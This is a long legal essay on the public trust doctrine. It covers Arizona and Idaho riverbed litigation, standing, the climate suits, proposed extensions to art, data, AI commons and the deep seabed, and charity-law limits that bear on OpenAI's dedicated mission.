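In 1987 the legislature gave up most of the state's claims to riverbeds. It kept the claim to the Colorado's bed, offered landowners along the Gila, Salt and Verde a deed for $25 an acre, and gave up the claims to the other riverbeds without charge. The governor had vetoed an earlier version as an attempt "to convey public assets to private parties". A public-interest law centre and three individuals sued on behalf of taxpayers and people who used the riverbeds for recreation. The attorneys general of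 eight other western states, including Idaho, filed a brief supporting them.

The challengers won in *Arizona Center for Law in the Public Interest v. Hassell*, which the Arizona Court of Appeals decided in 1991. Judge Fidel accepted that clearing up doubtful titles was a proper public purpose, but objected that the legislature had given the land away without finding out what it was worth, either in money or to the public. He held that someone had to examine whether the state's claim to each parcel was good, whether the land was still useful for trust purposes, what a fair price would be, and which conditions would protect the public. An agency could do this without a full trial for every parcel.

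Fidel based the decision on *Illinois Central* and on two features of Arizona's constitution, the separation of powers and the gift clause. He took the separation of powers to include judicial review of how the state disposes of trust property. The gift clause forbids the state to make "any donation or grant" to a private party. He also said that each state must develop its own law on these questions. *Hassell* therefore shows that the doctrine can be state law and still be beyond the legislature's power to change, because state law includes the state's constitution.

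The legislature tried again in 1995, with a law that barred judges from considering the public trust when they decided who held which water rights. The Arizona Supreme Court struck it down in 1999, in a case brought by the San Carlos Apache Tribe and others. "The Legislature cannot by legislation destroy the constitutional limits on its authority," it wrote. The court required judges to decide from the facts whether the trust applied to any particular water right. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Hull* (2001), the Arizona Court of Appeals rejected another attempt to give up riverbeds. Even a judge who dissented in part agreed that the new law did not provide the parcel-by-parcel assessment that *Hassell* required, mainly because its test of navigability did not match the federal one.

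These victories protected very little land. In 1992 the legislature had created a commission to decide which rivers were navigable in 1912. Under the Arizona Revised Statutes' *Title to bed of nonnavigable watercourse* (2005), a finding that a river was not navigable counts as a "waiver, relinquishment and disclaimer" of the state's claim to own the riverbed based on navigability. The commission found that only the Colorado had been navigable. A state appeals court largely upheld the last of these findings in 2023, and Bork and colleagues report that the parties chose not to appeal.

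The findings may well be correct, since the federal test is whether boats could have carried trade and travellers, and much of Arizona is desert. But the outcome is close to what the legislature wanted in 1987. A rule against giving away trust property does not protect property that the trustee can show it never held.

### Idaho rewrites the doctrine

Idaho's judges had developed one of the stronger versions of the doctrine. In 1983 the state's supreme court said it would take a "close look" at any disposal of trust property, a standard that Fidel borrowed for Arizona, and in 1995 it said that all water rights were subject to the trust. An environmental group also used the doctrine to challenge a timber sale near Priest Lake. In 1996 The Spokesman-Review reported on a bill to restrict the doctrine. Joe Hinson, a timber lobbyist quoted in the report, expected this bill and a companion to eliminate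 such arguments, saying, "It heads a lot of it off."

The bill became law as the Idaho Legislature's *Public Trust Doctrine* (1996). It describes the doctrine as common law and relies on each state's authority to define its own common law. Under the law, the doctrine is "solely a limitation" on the state's power to sell or encumber the beds of navigable waters. It does not apply to water rights, private property or the land Idaho holds to fund its schools and other institutions.

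This formally keeps the central rule of *Illinois Central*. But under another clause, nothing in the law limits the state's power to transfer the beds for navigation, commerce, agriculture, mining, forestry "or other uses", if the state land board judges that the grant complies with Idaho's statutes and constitution. That list is so broad that a board that wanted to approve a sale could easily find a permitted use.

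*Renouncing the Public Trust Doctrine* (Blumm, Dunning and Reed, 1997) argued that the Idaho law was invalid because it conflicted with the state constitution's declaration that water has a public character, and because federal law does not let a state end public rights in land it received when it joined the Union. Bork and colleagues also think the legislature went too far, but they found no reported decision on the law's validity 28 years after it passed. They add that officials seem to consider some of the same public values under a separate public interest test when they issue water permits.

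Idaho's experience suggests that a questionable limit on a trust can last for decades if nobody obtains a ruling against it. Arizona's legislature also tried to limit the trust, and it failed only because people kept suing.

Courts can also stop a legislature from giving the public rights that are too broad. A Montana law let people build duck blinds, moor boats and camp overnight along rivers, provided they kept away from occupied houses. The state's supreme court struck the law down in 1987 because these rights went beyond what people needed to enjoy the water.

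### Could the voters end a trust?

Arizona's decisions rest partly on constitutional clauses that the state's voters can amend. They could presumably repeal the gift clause or amend the constitution to confirm every private title to a riverbed. Pennsylvania's voters added a public trust to their constitution in 1971 and could remove it. If Kennedy was right that the trust does not depend on the US Constitution, federal law would probably not prevent these changes.

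On Blumm and Schaffer's theory, the voters of one state could not abolish the trust by amending their constitution, because the limit binds the state itself and not just its legislature. In *Hassell*, Judge Fidel similarly called the state's responsibility for its watercourses "an inabrogable attribute of statehood itself", which, taken literally, would survive any amendment. But he was reviewing a statute and had no reason to consider what the voters could do. The question remains largely untested. An amendment would probably work, at least if it left the public some access to the water, because judges would need a clear federal rule to overturn it and the Supreme Court has so far declined to supply one.

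It is less clear whether the voters would be entitled to end the trust. Blumm and Schaffer quote a Washington court that described the trust's main beneficiaries as people "who have not yet been born or who are too young to vote", none of whom could take part in a referendum. Still, an amendment usually takes longer than an ordinary statute and attracts more attention, so a company cannot obtain one simply by persuading a few dozen legislators. This answers much of Sax's worry about organised groups, but it does not protect people born later.

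Even a strong public trust is probably inalienable only in the sense that the trustee cannot end it, because the electorate that created the trustee may still be able to.

### Who may sue

A limit on a legislature has little effect unless someone can sue to enforce it. State attorneys general often bring these suits, as in the Illinois Central and U.S. Steel cases. But an attorney general may also approve of a transfer, as one did with the Illinois steel company grant of 1909.

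Other officials may lack authority to enforce the trust. In a case decided by Washington's supreme court in 1993, the state's Department of Ecology relied partly on the public trust to justify its attempt to restrain irrigators whose pumping was depriving ranchers downstream of water. The court said that the duty belonged to the state, not to any particular agency, and that no statute had assigned the department to carry it out.

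Many state courts fill this gap by giving members of the public standing, the right to bring a claim. In the 1970 Washington Park case, the Illinois Supreme Court let local taxpayers sue because the doctrine would mean little if its beneficiaries could not enforce it. California also lets the public challenge existing uses of water. Bork and colleagues note that elsewhere the state is responsible for some or all enforcement.

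People with standing to enforce a public trust still need a way to pay for lawyers. In *Hassell*, the Arizona Court of Appeals ordered the losing side to pay the challengers' legal fees. It reasoned that only a private party could have brought this case against a law the legislature itself had passed. The order covered the state as well as the landowners and companies that had joined the case to defend the law.

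Federal courts are stricter about who can sue. The US Constitution limits them to "cases" and "controversies", so a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. This rule defeated the public trust claim in *Protect Our Parks v. Chicago Park District* (2020), in which a nonprofit and several residents tried to stop the Obama Presidential Center from being built in Chicago's Jackson Park. Writing for the Seventh Circuit, then-Judge Amy Coney Barrett explained that a state cannot give people standing in federal court by giving it to them in its own courts. The plaintiffs alleged that the city was breaking Illinois law, but this did not injure them any differently from other residents. The court ordered the trust claim dismissed without deciding whether it was right, so an Illinois court could still have heard it.

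### The climate cases

Two groups of young people asked federal courts to apply the doctrine to the national government. Both argued that the government held the atmosphere in trust and had failed to protect it from greenhouse gases.

A federal judge in Washington, D.C. dismissed the first case, *Alec L.*, in 2012. The judge read *PPL Montana* as holding that the doctrine exists only in state law, and said that courts should follow the Supreme Court's carefully considered language even if it was dictum. The judge also held that the Clean Air Act had displaced any federal trust claim that might once have existed. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in a short unpublished opinion in 2014, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

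In the second case, *Juliana v. United States*, Judge Ann Aiken of the federal court in Oregon reached the opposite result in 2016. She thought that *PPL Montana* was not really about the public trust and that it did not address federal property. She saw no reason why the principles of *Illinois Central* could apply to Idaho but not to the United States.

The Ninth Circuit ended the case without deciding who was right. In January 2020 a divided panel "reluctantly" ordered its dismissal for lack of standing. The judges accepted that climate change was a grave threat and that the government had contributed to it. But the plaintiffs wanted a court-ordered plan to reduce emissions, which the panel, quoted by Smith, said would involve "a host of complex policy decisions" that belong to the other branches. The plaintiffs then asked for little more than a declaration of their rights, and Aiken let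 them continue. In May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered Aiken to dismiss the case, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court refused to review that order. A federal judge in Montana followed *Juliana* in October 2025, when he dismissed *Lighthiser v. Trump*, a challenge by young people to executive orders promoting fossil fuels.

State courts are not always more receptive. A young plaintiff also lost a similar case in Arizona, where officials argued that the doctrine covered only navigable streambeds and that a state statute prohibited agencies from acting on greenhouse gases (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2013).

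The federal rulings leave the reach of the trust formally unsettled, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on the remedy a plaintiff requests. Illinois asked for a declaration that it owned a lakebed, which a court can grant in a sentence. The *Juliana* plaintiffs initially asked the court to supervise a large part of the national economy. A suit to stop a board from handing over control of an AI developer would be more like the Illinois case, while a suit to make the board pursue its mission better would be more like *Juliana*.

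### Judges against legislatures

Huffman objects that a strong public trust doctrine lets judges overrule elected representatives. The US system gives lawmaking to legislatures, and he argues that a judge who announces a new public right is making law. Each new right also imposes a new duty on someone, often an owner who bought property under the old rules and will get no compensation. An owner whom a legislature treats unfairly can go to court, but has no such recourse when the court itself made the law.

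Huffman supports his case by quoting a magazine article that praises the law professor Mary Wood, who argues that governments hold the atmosphere in trust, for devising "a brilliant end run around any U.S. president, governor, senator, agency". He also doubts that judges want this role. By his count in 2015, law review articles had cited Sax's two main articles on the doctrine about 26 times for every citation by a court. The ratio is weak evidence because academics cite one another constantly, but the results in *Alec L.* and *Juliana* are consistent with his view.

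In many leading cases, though, judges returned the decision to the public's representatives. *Illinois Central* upheld a repeal by an elected legislature. The Mono Lake decision sent Los Angeles's water rights back to officials for reconsideration, and *Hassell* left Arizona's legislature free to release riverbeds once an agency had examined them. In these cases the doctrine works more like a requirement to keep the decision open, or to make it again with better information, than like a veto.

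This reply does not cover every case. When a federal judge stopped Loyola University's landfill, no later legislature had asked for the land back. The state still had the lakebed and could use it for something else, but it could not do what its elected legislators had chosen. Huffman's description is accurate here, and a defender of the doctrine has to argue that some choices are bad enough, or hard enough to reverse, to justify overriding them.

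His point about owners also has force. Arizona's landowners had paid taxes on their parcels for decades before the state claimed them. Fidel saw nothing unfair in the state's late claim, and the US Supreme Court had taken a similar view of Mississippi's tidelands in 1988. In *PPL Montana*, however, the Court treated the company's reliance on Montana's long failure to claim title as some evidence that the rivers had never been navigable. Neither approach compensates an owner who relied on the state's inaction and then loses the case.

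## Can a public trust cover things other than land and water, or be owed to all humanity?

Treating an AI developer's mission as held in public trust would require extending the doctrine from lakebeds and rivers to a mission, and from the people of Illinois to all humanity. Lawyers have attempted both extensions, mostly separately, and the results show which parts of the doctrine depend on Illinois having owned a particular piece of land.

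### Game birds and the air

In 1896, four years after *Illinois Central*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Connecticut's conviction of a man named Geer for possessing game birds that he meant to send out of the state. The Court reasoned that wild animals belong to the people in common and that the state controls them "as a trust for the benefit of the people". In *The Public Trust in Data*, Huq (2022) lists the case among the early extensions of the doctrine.

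In *Geer*, though, the word "trust" helped to justify a legislature's power, whereas Field had used it to deny one. The Court overruled *Geer* in 1979, in a case about minnows, and dismissed state ownership of wild animals as a legal fiction. Many states still describe themselves as trustees of wildlife in their own law.

After Sax's 1970 article, state courts extended the doctrine to more kinds of property. *Common Heritage as Public Trust* (Mirasola, 2024) summarises law professor Richard Lazarus's 1986 list of these, which includes dry beaches, rural parkland, battlefields and archaeological remains. Most of these are still land.

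Air is harder to bring under the doctrine. In 2013 a plurality of Pennsylvania's supreme court counted "ambient air" among the resources the state holds in trust, in a case about a law that forced towns to accept gas drilling. The justices relied on the trust in the state constitution, so they did not have to extend the common law.

Wood and other advocates of an atmospheric trust want to make every government a trustee of the whole atmosphere. Federal judges have dismissed their main cases. Another difficulty is that no government can keep the atmosphere in good condition alone, because emissions from everywhere else mix into it. Illinois, by contrast, could have kept Chicago's harbour in public hands by refusing to sign a deed. A court could still hold each government responsible for its own share of the damage to the atmosphere, but it would be enforcing a duty not to pollute rather than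 a rule against giving something away.

### Paintings

Works of art are easy to identify and control. *Extending the Public Trust Doctrine*, an essay by Whiteman, a law student at the University of Chicago, proposes a public trust over culturally significant works. The owner of a work, even a private collector, would be its trustee and would have to preserve it from destruction and give the public reasonable access. Whiteman argues that protecting beautiful paintings is a logical next step because courts already protect beautiful scenery under the doctrine. Some courts have also let the public cross privately owned sand to reach the sea, which Whiteman takes as a precedent for access to private collections.

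No court has agreed. Whiteman quotes a California court that refused to be the first to protect the viewing of public art under the doctrine, because "it is not a natural resource".

The history of the doctrine supplies a better reason for treating paintings differently from lakebeds. States held their lakebeds in trust before any private buyer came along, whereas a painting usually starts as private property. If a court declared the painting's owner a trustee, it would take away rights she already had, and she could reasonably ask for compensation.

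The foreign laws that Whiteman offers as models mostly avoid this problem by letting owners keep their title. The United Kingdom can delay the export of a national treasure to give a British buyer time to raise the money. The owner still gets paid, so the scheme is more like a right to make the first offer than an inalienability rule. Italy goes further and bars some works from leaving the country permanently, but an owner can generally still sell to someone who will keep the work in Italy.

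### Personal data

Huq proposes a public trust for the records that phones, apps and sensors create about people. A city would pass an ordinance declaring that data produced within its borders belongs to the public. The city would be the legal owner and trustee, but the data would stay on companies' servers so that officials could not browse it. Companies could keep using the data if they paid fees and accepted conditions, such as a ban on training facial recognition systems on people's photographs.

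Huq would start with data about people's movements, because cities already collect some of it. Since 2019, New York has required companies such as Uber and Lyft to report the time, place and fare of each trip and what the driver earned. A firm that wins the contract to run Barcelona's shared bicycles has to give its data to the city, but neither arrangement makes the public the owner of the data.

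An official called a data trustee would enforce the trust. The trustee could ask a court to stop a misuse, demand an account of how a company was using the data, and reclaim data from anyone who had obtained it improperly. Huq also suggests letting members of the public sue.

Data is non-rival: one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, whereas a railway company that fills part of a harbour leaves less water for ships. Huq replies that the doctrine guards against spoilage by exclusively private use, and that aggregated data can spoil the wider society by affecting inequality and elections. That is a good reason to regulate the companies, but it fits less well with a rule about alienation, because a city that gives a company a copy of its data still has the data. The nearest equivalent of Field's irrevocable grant would be a release that nobody can undo, because a company may have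 copied the records many times before anyone asks for them back.

The proposal also depends on the city being able to become the data's owner by declaring that it is. Huq points out that US copyright law does not protect bare facts, so nobody else owns the data or can complain of losing it. He adds that ownership would help the city under free-speech law, which gives a government more freedom to choose its own customers than to regulate how others use data. A company could fairly answer that if nobody can own these facts, a city can't either, and that calling a regulation "ownership" should not change how a court reviews it.

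No court appears to have recognised such a trust. Huq wants elected bodies, not courts, to create it, which would meet Huffman's objection that judges are making law. But the trust would then lose much of its permanence. Huq says that judicial review of a legislated trust "locks in democratic choices", but an ordinary ordinance does so only until a later council repeals it or the state legislature overrides the city. The trust would probably have to be in a state constitution to get the kind of protection that Chicago's harbour received.

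### A commons for AI

Scholars and campaigners make different arguments for treating AI systems or their training data as common property. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, the scholar Garrido-Merchán (2026) classifies ways of sharing data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests of AI systems) and energy. The examples include data cooperatives and BigScience, a collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer.

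The framework comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had managed them successfully for generations. Such groups tend to have clear boundaries, rules that members can change, and penalties that start small. Garrido-Merchán applies these principles to AI and answers the point about non-rival data more concretely than Huq does. Copying a dataset does not use it up, but someone has to host, document and maintain it, and computing power is limited.

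This is institutional analysis and does not depend on the public trust doctrine. In Ostrom's commons, the users make the rules and can normally change them or close the commons down, whereas the trustee of a public trust cannot simply decide to stop being trustee. A commons model would give a developer a way to share control, but it would not create an obligation that the people sharing control could never release.

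*The Legal Argument*, an unsigned page on a campaign website, argues that AI training makes the accumulated structure of human knowledge "computationally explicit", and that this structure should be treated legally like navigable waters. It reasons that because no single generation created the structure, none may dispose of it. The page cites no case, and its description of the doctrine as a "constitutional anchor" is hard to reconcile with *PPL Montana*.

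The grievance behind the argument is real, because millions of people wrote the material that models learn from and most received nothing for it. But training a model on a library's books does not remove them from the library. The company keeps the trained model to itself, but it built that model, and no government has ever held it. The doctrine offers little guidance on who should own new things that people make from common materials.

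### The seabed that belongs to mankind

Under international law, the deep seabed already belongs, on paper, to everyone. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that new technology would let rich countries seize the minerals there. He proposed using the proceeds from mining them to help poor countries instead. The UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind" in 1970, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made this a treaty rule in 1982.

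The treaty comes closer than any American case to an inalienable obligation held for humanity. Article 137 vests all rights in this area's resources in mankind as a whole, with the International Seabed Authority acting on mankind's behalf, and makes the resources "not subject to alienation". Miners can acquire minerals only after digging them up, and only under the Authority's rules. In another article, the member states agree never to amend the basic principle of common heritage.

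Mirasola argues that lawyers should read common heritage as a kind of public trust. Both ideas claim descent from the Roman law of the sea, and Pardo and Sax revived them within three years of each other, to protect large groups of people who were losing out to powerful ones. States have argued for decades about what "common heritage" requires. Mirasola thinks they would make more progress by taking four questions from trust law and answering them separately for each resource:

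- What is held in trust, and why?
- Who are the beneficiaries, and do they include future generations?
- Who is the trustee, and what must it do to protect the resource?
- How can the beneficiaries act against a trustee that fails them?

For the deep seabed, the treaty has fairly good answers to all but the last of these questions. Its special court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, is open to member states, the Authority, its mining arm and companies with mining contracts, but not to ordinary people. Mirasola knows of no international tribunal where a citizen could enforce rights under the treaty, so mankind has to rely on governments to defend the minerals it owns.

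Those governments have already changed the terms. The original treaty required mining companies to share technology with the Authority's mining arm, limited production to protect countries with mines on land, and directed proceeds towards developing countries. The United States voted against it, and most other industrial countries stayed out. A 1994 agreement removed the technology rule, required the mining arm to operate on commercial principles, and arranged the seats on the Authority's council so that rich countries could block payments to poor ones. Most of the holdouts then joined, but the United States still has not. Mirasola says the changes "eviscerated" the treaty's redistributive aims.

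The Area remained the common heritage of mankind throughout. As with Chicago's lakebed, the rule protected the asset much better than the purpose it was held for. A defender of the 1994 agreement could argue, perhaps correctly, that a treaty without the industrial countries would have produced no mining revenue for anyone. But in the negotiations, mankind was represented only by states that themselves stood to gain or lose.

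States outside the treaty can also act without the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered US officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction. The Moon's legal status as common heritage is even weaker. A 1979 treaty also declared the Moon the common heritage of mankind, but by Mirasola's count only eighteen states had ratified it, none of them with a significant independent space programme.

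Mirasola proposes a framework for negotiators, and no court has ruled that common heritage is a public trust. He also does not claim that trust law would forbid every transfer, since American courts have rarely held that it does.

### States as trustees of humanity

The deep-sea treaty provides for the management of a particular asset, the ocean floor. Some international lawyers start instead by asking to whom governments owe their duties. On their theories, anyone with enough power over other people's lives may owe them something like a trustee's care, even if there is no property to hold in trust.

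In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) compares the old idea of a sovereign state to a large estate, separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. He thinks a modern state is more like a small flat in a crowded building, where whatever one family does affects the others. A government that dams a river or bans a food export can harm millions of foreigners who cannot vote in its elections.

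Each state is therefore a trustee for both its own citizens and humanity. Its duties to outsiders are modest. In an earlier version of the article, subtitled "The Minimal Other-Regarding Obligations", Benvenisti argues that governments should consider the effects of their policies abroad even when no treaty requires it, but may still put their own citizens first.

Enforcement would come mainly from giving foreigners a hearing. According to a contribution to Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), an online discussion of the article, the theory relies on participation and accountability and does not license one state to intervene in another. That reassurance was necessary because colonial powers often described themselves as trustees for the peoples they ruled. A trustee whom the beneficiaries did not choose and cannot remove can use the word to justify almost anything.

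The International Court of Justice used Benvenisti's phrase in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which describes present generations as "trustees of humanity" who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. Benvenisti (2026) argues in *Trustees of Humanity* that the opinion supports his theory in several respects. But in the paragraph after the one containing the phrase, the Court limits the idea to guiding the interpretation of existing rules, "without displacing or exceeding the limits of the applicable law". The Court also assigns the trusteeship to whole generations, which cannot be sued.

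Another part of the opinion may do more for enforcement. According to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Court found that states owe their duties to protect the climate to the international community as a whole. In principle, a state can then object to a breach on humanity's behalf even if it has suffered no special harm, though only governments can do so.

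Criddle and Fox-Decent argue in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) that a state's right to govern depends on its acting as a fiduciary for the people under its power, above all by giving them secure and equal freedom. They consider international institutions fiduciaries too. Gowder's review of the book, *Institutions and Instrumentalization in International Law* (2017), explains that under this theory a state owes its primary duties to its own people and shares secondary duties to humanity with other states and international bodies.

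This theory covers disabilities, meaning the lack of a legal power, as well as duties. Under international law, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, such as the bans on slavery and genocide. If two governments signed an agreement to trade slaves, they would break a rule, and their agreement would also have no legal effect. In a 2009 article, Criddle and Fox-Decent explained such norms as limits built into a fiduciary's authority. Because a state acts on its people's behalf, they argued, it cannot have the power to agree to their enslavement.

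However, the list of peremptory norms is short and covers only the worst things governments do. It includes nothing like a promise to share the benefits of a technology. Enforcement is also scattered among national courts, human rights courts, UN bodies and other states, and a government that ignores all of them usually stays in power. Above all, the theory is about public authority. A company may affect as many people as a small state does, but it does not claim a right to govern them, so anyone applying the theory to an AI developer would first have to show that the developer's power is of the same kind as public authority.

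### Does the doctrine lose its content as it spreads?

Lazarus argued in 1986 that the public trust doctrine had outlived its usefulness. According to Mirasola, Lazarus's argument was that the doctrine helped when few statutes protected the environment, but legislatures had since passed many. He thought that relying on an old property rule distracted lawyers from the more important work of improving those statutes. Blumm answers that Lazarus was too optimistic about what federal statutes achieve.

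The history in Arizona and Idaho partly supports Blumm, since a legislature that can pass a protective statute can also repeal it. Lazarus's argument is strongest for everyday pollution, which an agency with inspectors can handle better than a judge, and weaker for a single irreversible transfer. His reasoning also implies that the doctrine should be most useful where there is little legislation. There is less legislation on AI than on water pollution, though the amount is growing each year.

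Others object that a doctrine covering oysters, battlefields and sunsets no longer has a definite meaning. Sax himself wrote that the public trust "has no life of its own and no intrinsic content", and called it a name for courts' concerns about failures of the democratic process. If it is only that, a court could apply it to anything valuable that a government has managed badly.

The law professor Carol Rose offered a narrower account in 1986, and Mirasola adopts it as one possible justification. Some property becomes more valuable as more people use it. A road that connects ten towns is worth more to each town than a road that connects two, but a private owner at one end could demand excessive payment from all the others. Rose thought this explained why the law had kept roads and waterways open, and that recreation and free speech might have similar benefits. Her account usefully limits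 what the trust can cover, although she admitted that people will disagree about which activities bring a society together.

### What successful extensions have in common

In 1996 the Supreme Court of India cancelled a ninety-nine-year lease of protected forest to a company that had built a motel there and wanted to redirect a river to protect the motel from floods. The judges cited *Illinois Central*, the Mono Lake decision and Sax's article. The doctrine moved from American to Indian law fairly easily because the case had three features that most successful extensions share.

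The asset was identifiable, so the court could say exactly what the company had to give back. The public depended on it for a forest and a river that nobody could replace. A government also already controlled it, so the judges only had to tell an existing owner what it could not do.

The less successful proposals usually lack at least one of these. Nobody controls the atmosphere as a whole. A painting is identifiable, but its private owner never held it for the public, and few people depend on any particular painting. A city could identify its residents' travel records, but it would have to make itself their owner. It is harder still to say whether an AI developer's mission is the right kind of thing to hold in trust.

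Governments can create a trustee by treaty where none exists, as they did for the deep seabed. Nobody was in charge of the ocean floor before 1982, and the treaty's member states created the International Seabed Authority to manage it. Legislatures could likewise create trustees for data or computing power. Courts have been much less willing to do so.

Courts have occasionally imposed public trust duties outside government. In *Matthews v. Bay Head Improvement Association* (1984), which Huq cites as a beach-access case, a private nonprofit ran nearly all of the beach in a New Jersey town and admitted only residents. The state's supreme court ordered it to open its membership to the general public. The court treated the association as a quasi-public body because it had a virtual monopoly over the beachfront, worked closely with the town and did much of what a town government would do. The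 ruling also depended on the public's existing right to use the sea beside the beach.

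## What already stops a board from giving away a charitable mission?

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, and American law already restricts what charities may do with their property. Holding it to a purpose therefore doesn't require stretching the law as far as the New Jersey judges did when they opened Bay Head's beach, where they had to treat a private nonprofit almost as part of the town. The simplest kind of charity is the charitable trust, in which a trustee holds property for a public purpose instead of for named people. Most large American charities are corporations run by directors, and courts apply a mixture of trust law and company law to them.

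### A college and its charter

In 1769 a royal charter created Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and gave control of it to twelve trustees, who would choose their own successors. The trustees dismissed the president in 1815, and the state's politicians took his side. The next year the legislature renamed the college Dartmouth University, raised the number of trustees to twenty-one, and let the governor and his council appoint the new ones. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the treasurer, who had joined the university and taken the charter, seal and account books with him.

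The trustees won in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). Chief Justice John Marshall of the U.S. Supreme Court treated the charter as a contract. Donors had given money on the understanding that trustees chosen under the charter would always use it for the charter's purposes, so the new law violated the Constitution's protection of contracts. The Illinois Central later invoked the same protection without success.

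Marshall accepted that a legislature may reorganise the public bodies it creates to govern, such as towns, so the outcome depended on whether Dartmouth was public or private. He found it private, because private donors had paid for it and its trustees held no public office. This should worry anyone who wants to call an AI developer's mission a public trust, because a legislature would have more freedom to rewrite that mission if the developer were a public institution in Marshall's sense.

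The decision protected the trustees' control of the college but did little to hold them to its purpose. The founder, Eleazar Wheelock, had raised money in Britain for a school for Native Americans, mostly through the preaching of Samson Occom, a Mohegan minister. The charter listed Native youth first, then English youth "and any others". By 1771 Occom was complaining to Wheelock that the college had few or no Native students, and fewer than twenty Native Americans graduated in its first two hundred years. The charter permitted this, but the British donors had thought their money was for Native students.

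In a separate opinion, Justice Joseph Story pointed out that a state could reserve the right to amend a charter when granting it. Many states later did so, including Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. A modern charity therefore has less protection from its legislature than Dartmouth had.

### The hospital that wanted to run clinics

A California case comes closer to the problem of a board that wants to do something else. Franciscan sisters founded Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles in the 1920s. In 1971 the nonprofit corporation that owned it leased the hospital to a for-profit company for twenty-five years, with options to renew. The directors planned to use the rent to open free clinics in poor parts of the city, but the state's attorney general, Evelle Younger, objected.

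The California Court of Appeal agreed with Younger in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). The directors argued that the corporation's articles were broad enough to cover clinics. The court ruled that because the corporation had been set up to run a hospital and had done so for over forty years, it could spend some of its money on clinics but could not abandon the hospital for them. It ruled this way even though the clinics were charitable and might have done a great deal of good.

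Pennsylvania's rule about gas royalties would have required only that the charity keep the rent and spend it properly. The California judges went further and protected the activity itself, much as Field had protected Illinois's control of the harbour.

A charity's purpose is better protected when it is specific. If the sisters had set up a corporation "to promote health in Los Angeles", its directors could probably have switched from a hospital to clinics without asking anyone. A purpose such as benefiting humanity permits far more than running a hospital, so a court would find it harder to say that a board had abandoned it.

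### As near as possible

A court can move charitable property to a similar purpose when the original has become impossible or impracticable or, in some states, wasteful. This power is called cy pres, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery before his trustees had spent it, and his relatives wanted the money. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the highest court in Massachusetts used cy pres to redirect the money to the education and support of freed people.

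Courts have usually refused to apply cy pres when the only reason was that the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares for the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, a rich area in California. The shares were worth about $10 million, but after Shell bought the oil company, the fund held more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. The attorney general opposed the request, and in 1986 the judge denied it because the foundation could still spend the money in Marin.

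Cy pres, which lets a board with a good enough reason ask a judge to change a charity's purpose, is the clearest difference between charity law and the public trust doctrine of *Illinois Central*. Field described no procedure by which Illinois could get permission to part with the whole harbour. A charitable corporation's board can also often amend its statement of purpose, though in California an amendment does not by itself free the property the charity already holds from the original purpose. Many changes never reach a judge, because the board negotiates with the attorney general, who agrees not to object.

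### Who speaks for the beneficiaries

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue. In England the attorney general acted for them on the Crown's behalf, and American states gave the job to their own attorneys general. Dissenting directors can sometimes sue too. In 1964 the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees challenge the majority's plan to stop teaching osteopathy and become an ordinary medical school. But members of the public generally can't sue. In this respect charity law is weaker than the public trust doctrine in states such as Illinois, where local taxpayers could sue over a few acres of Washington Park.

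Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also has authority, because the OpenAI Foundation does business and holds assets there.

Two elected state officials therefore act for eight billion people, most of whom cannot vote for either of them. These officials also have local interests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) settled the state's review of OpenAI's restructuring. Its opening statements mention thousands of jobs, tax revenue and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California. A trustee's lawyer would notice the conflict of interest, although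 none of this shows that the attorney general put jobs ahead of humanity's interests.

A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that state intervention in a corporate charter "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals.

### What OpenAI dedicated "irrevocably"

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, dated December 8, 2015, is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's registry of charities. The fifth article makes OpenAI's property "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in the third article, and bars any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, officer or other private person. If OpenAI dissolved, any assets left after its debts were paid would go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

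American charities commonly adopt such wording to qualify for tax exemption, but it is still binding. It dedicates the property to the purposes but does not prevent those purposes from changing. Under the bylaws in the same filing, the directors are the corporation's only members. They elect themselves or their successors to the board and vote on amendments to the certificate. OpenAI's founders had given its board much the same independence as Dartmouth's trustees had.

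OpenAI has described its purpose in several ways since then:

- In the 2015 certificate, the specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".
- In 2016 OpenAI told the US tax authority that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.
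- In the 2017 registration form, the goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".
- By April 2025 the purpose in the certificate was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, as quoted in an open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025).
- The tax return for 2024, released in November 2025, repeats the AGI wording. Gioino reports that it omits the word "safely", which had been in the earlier returns.

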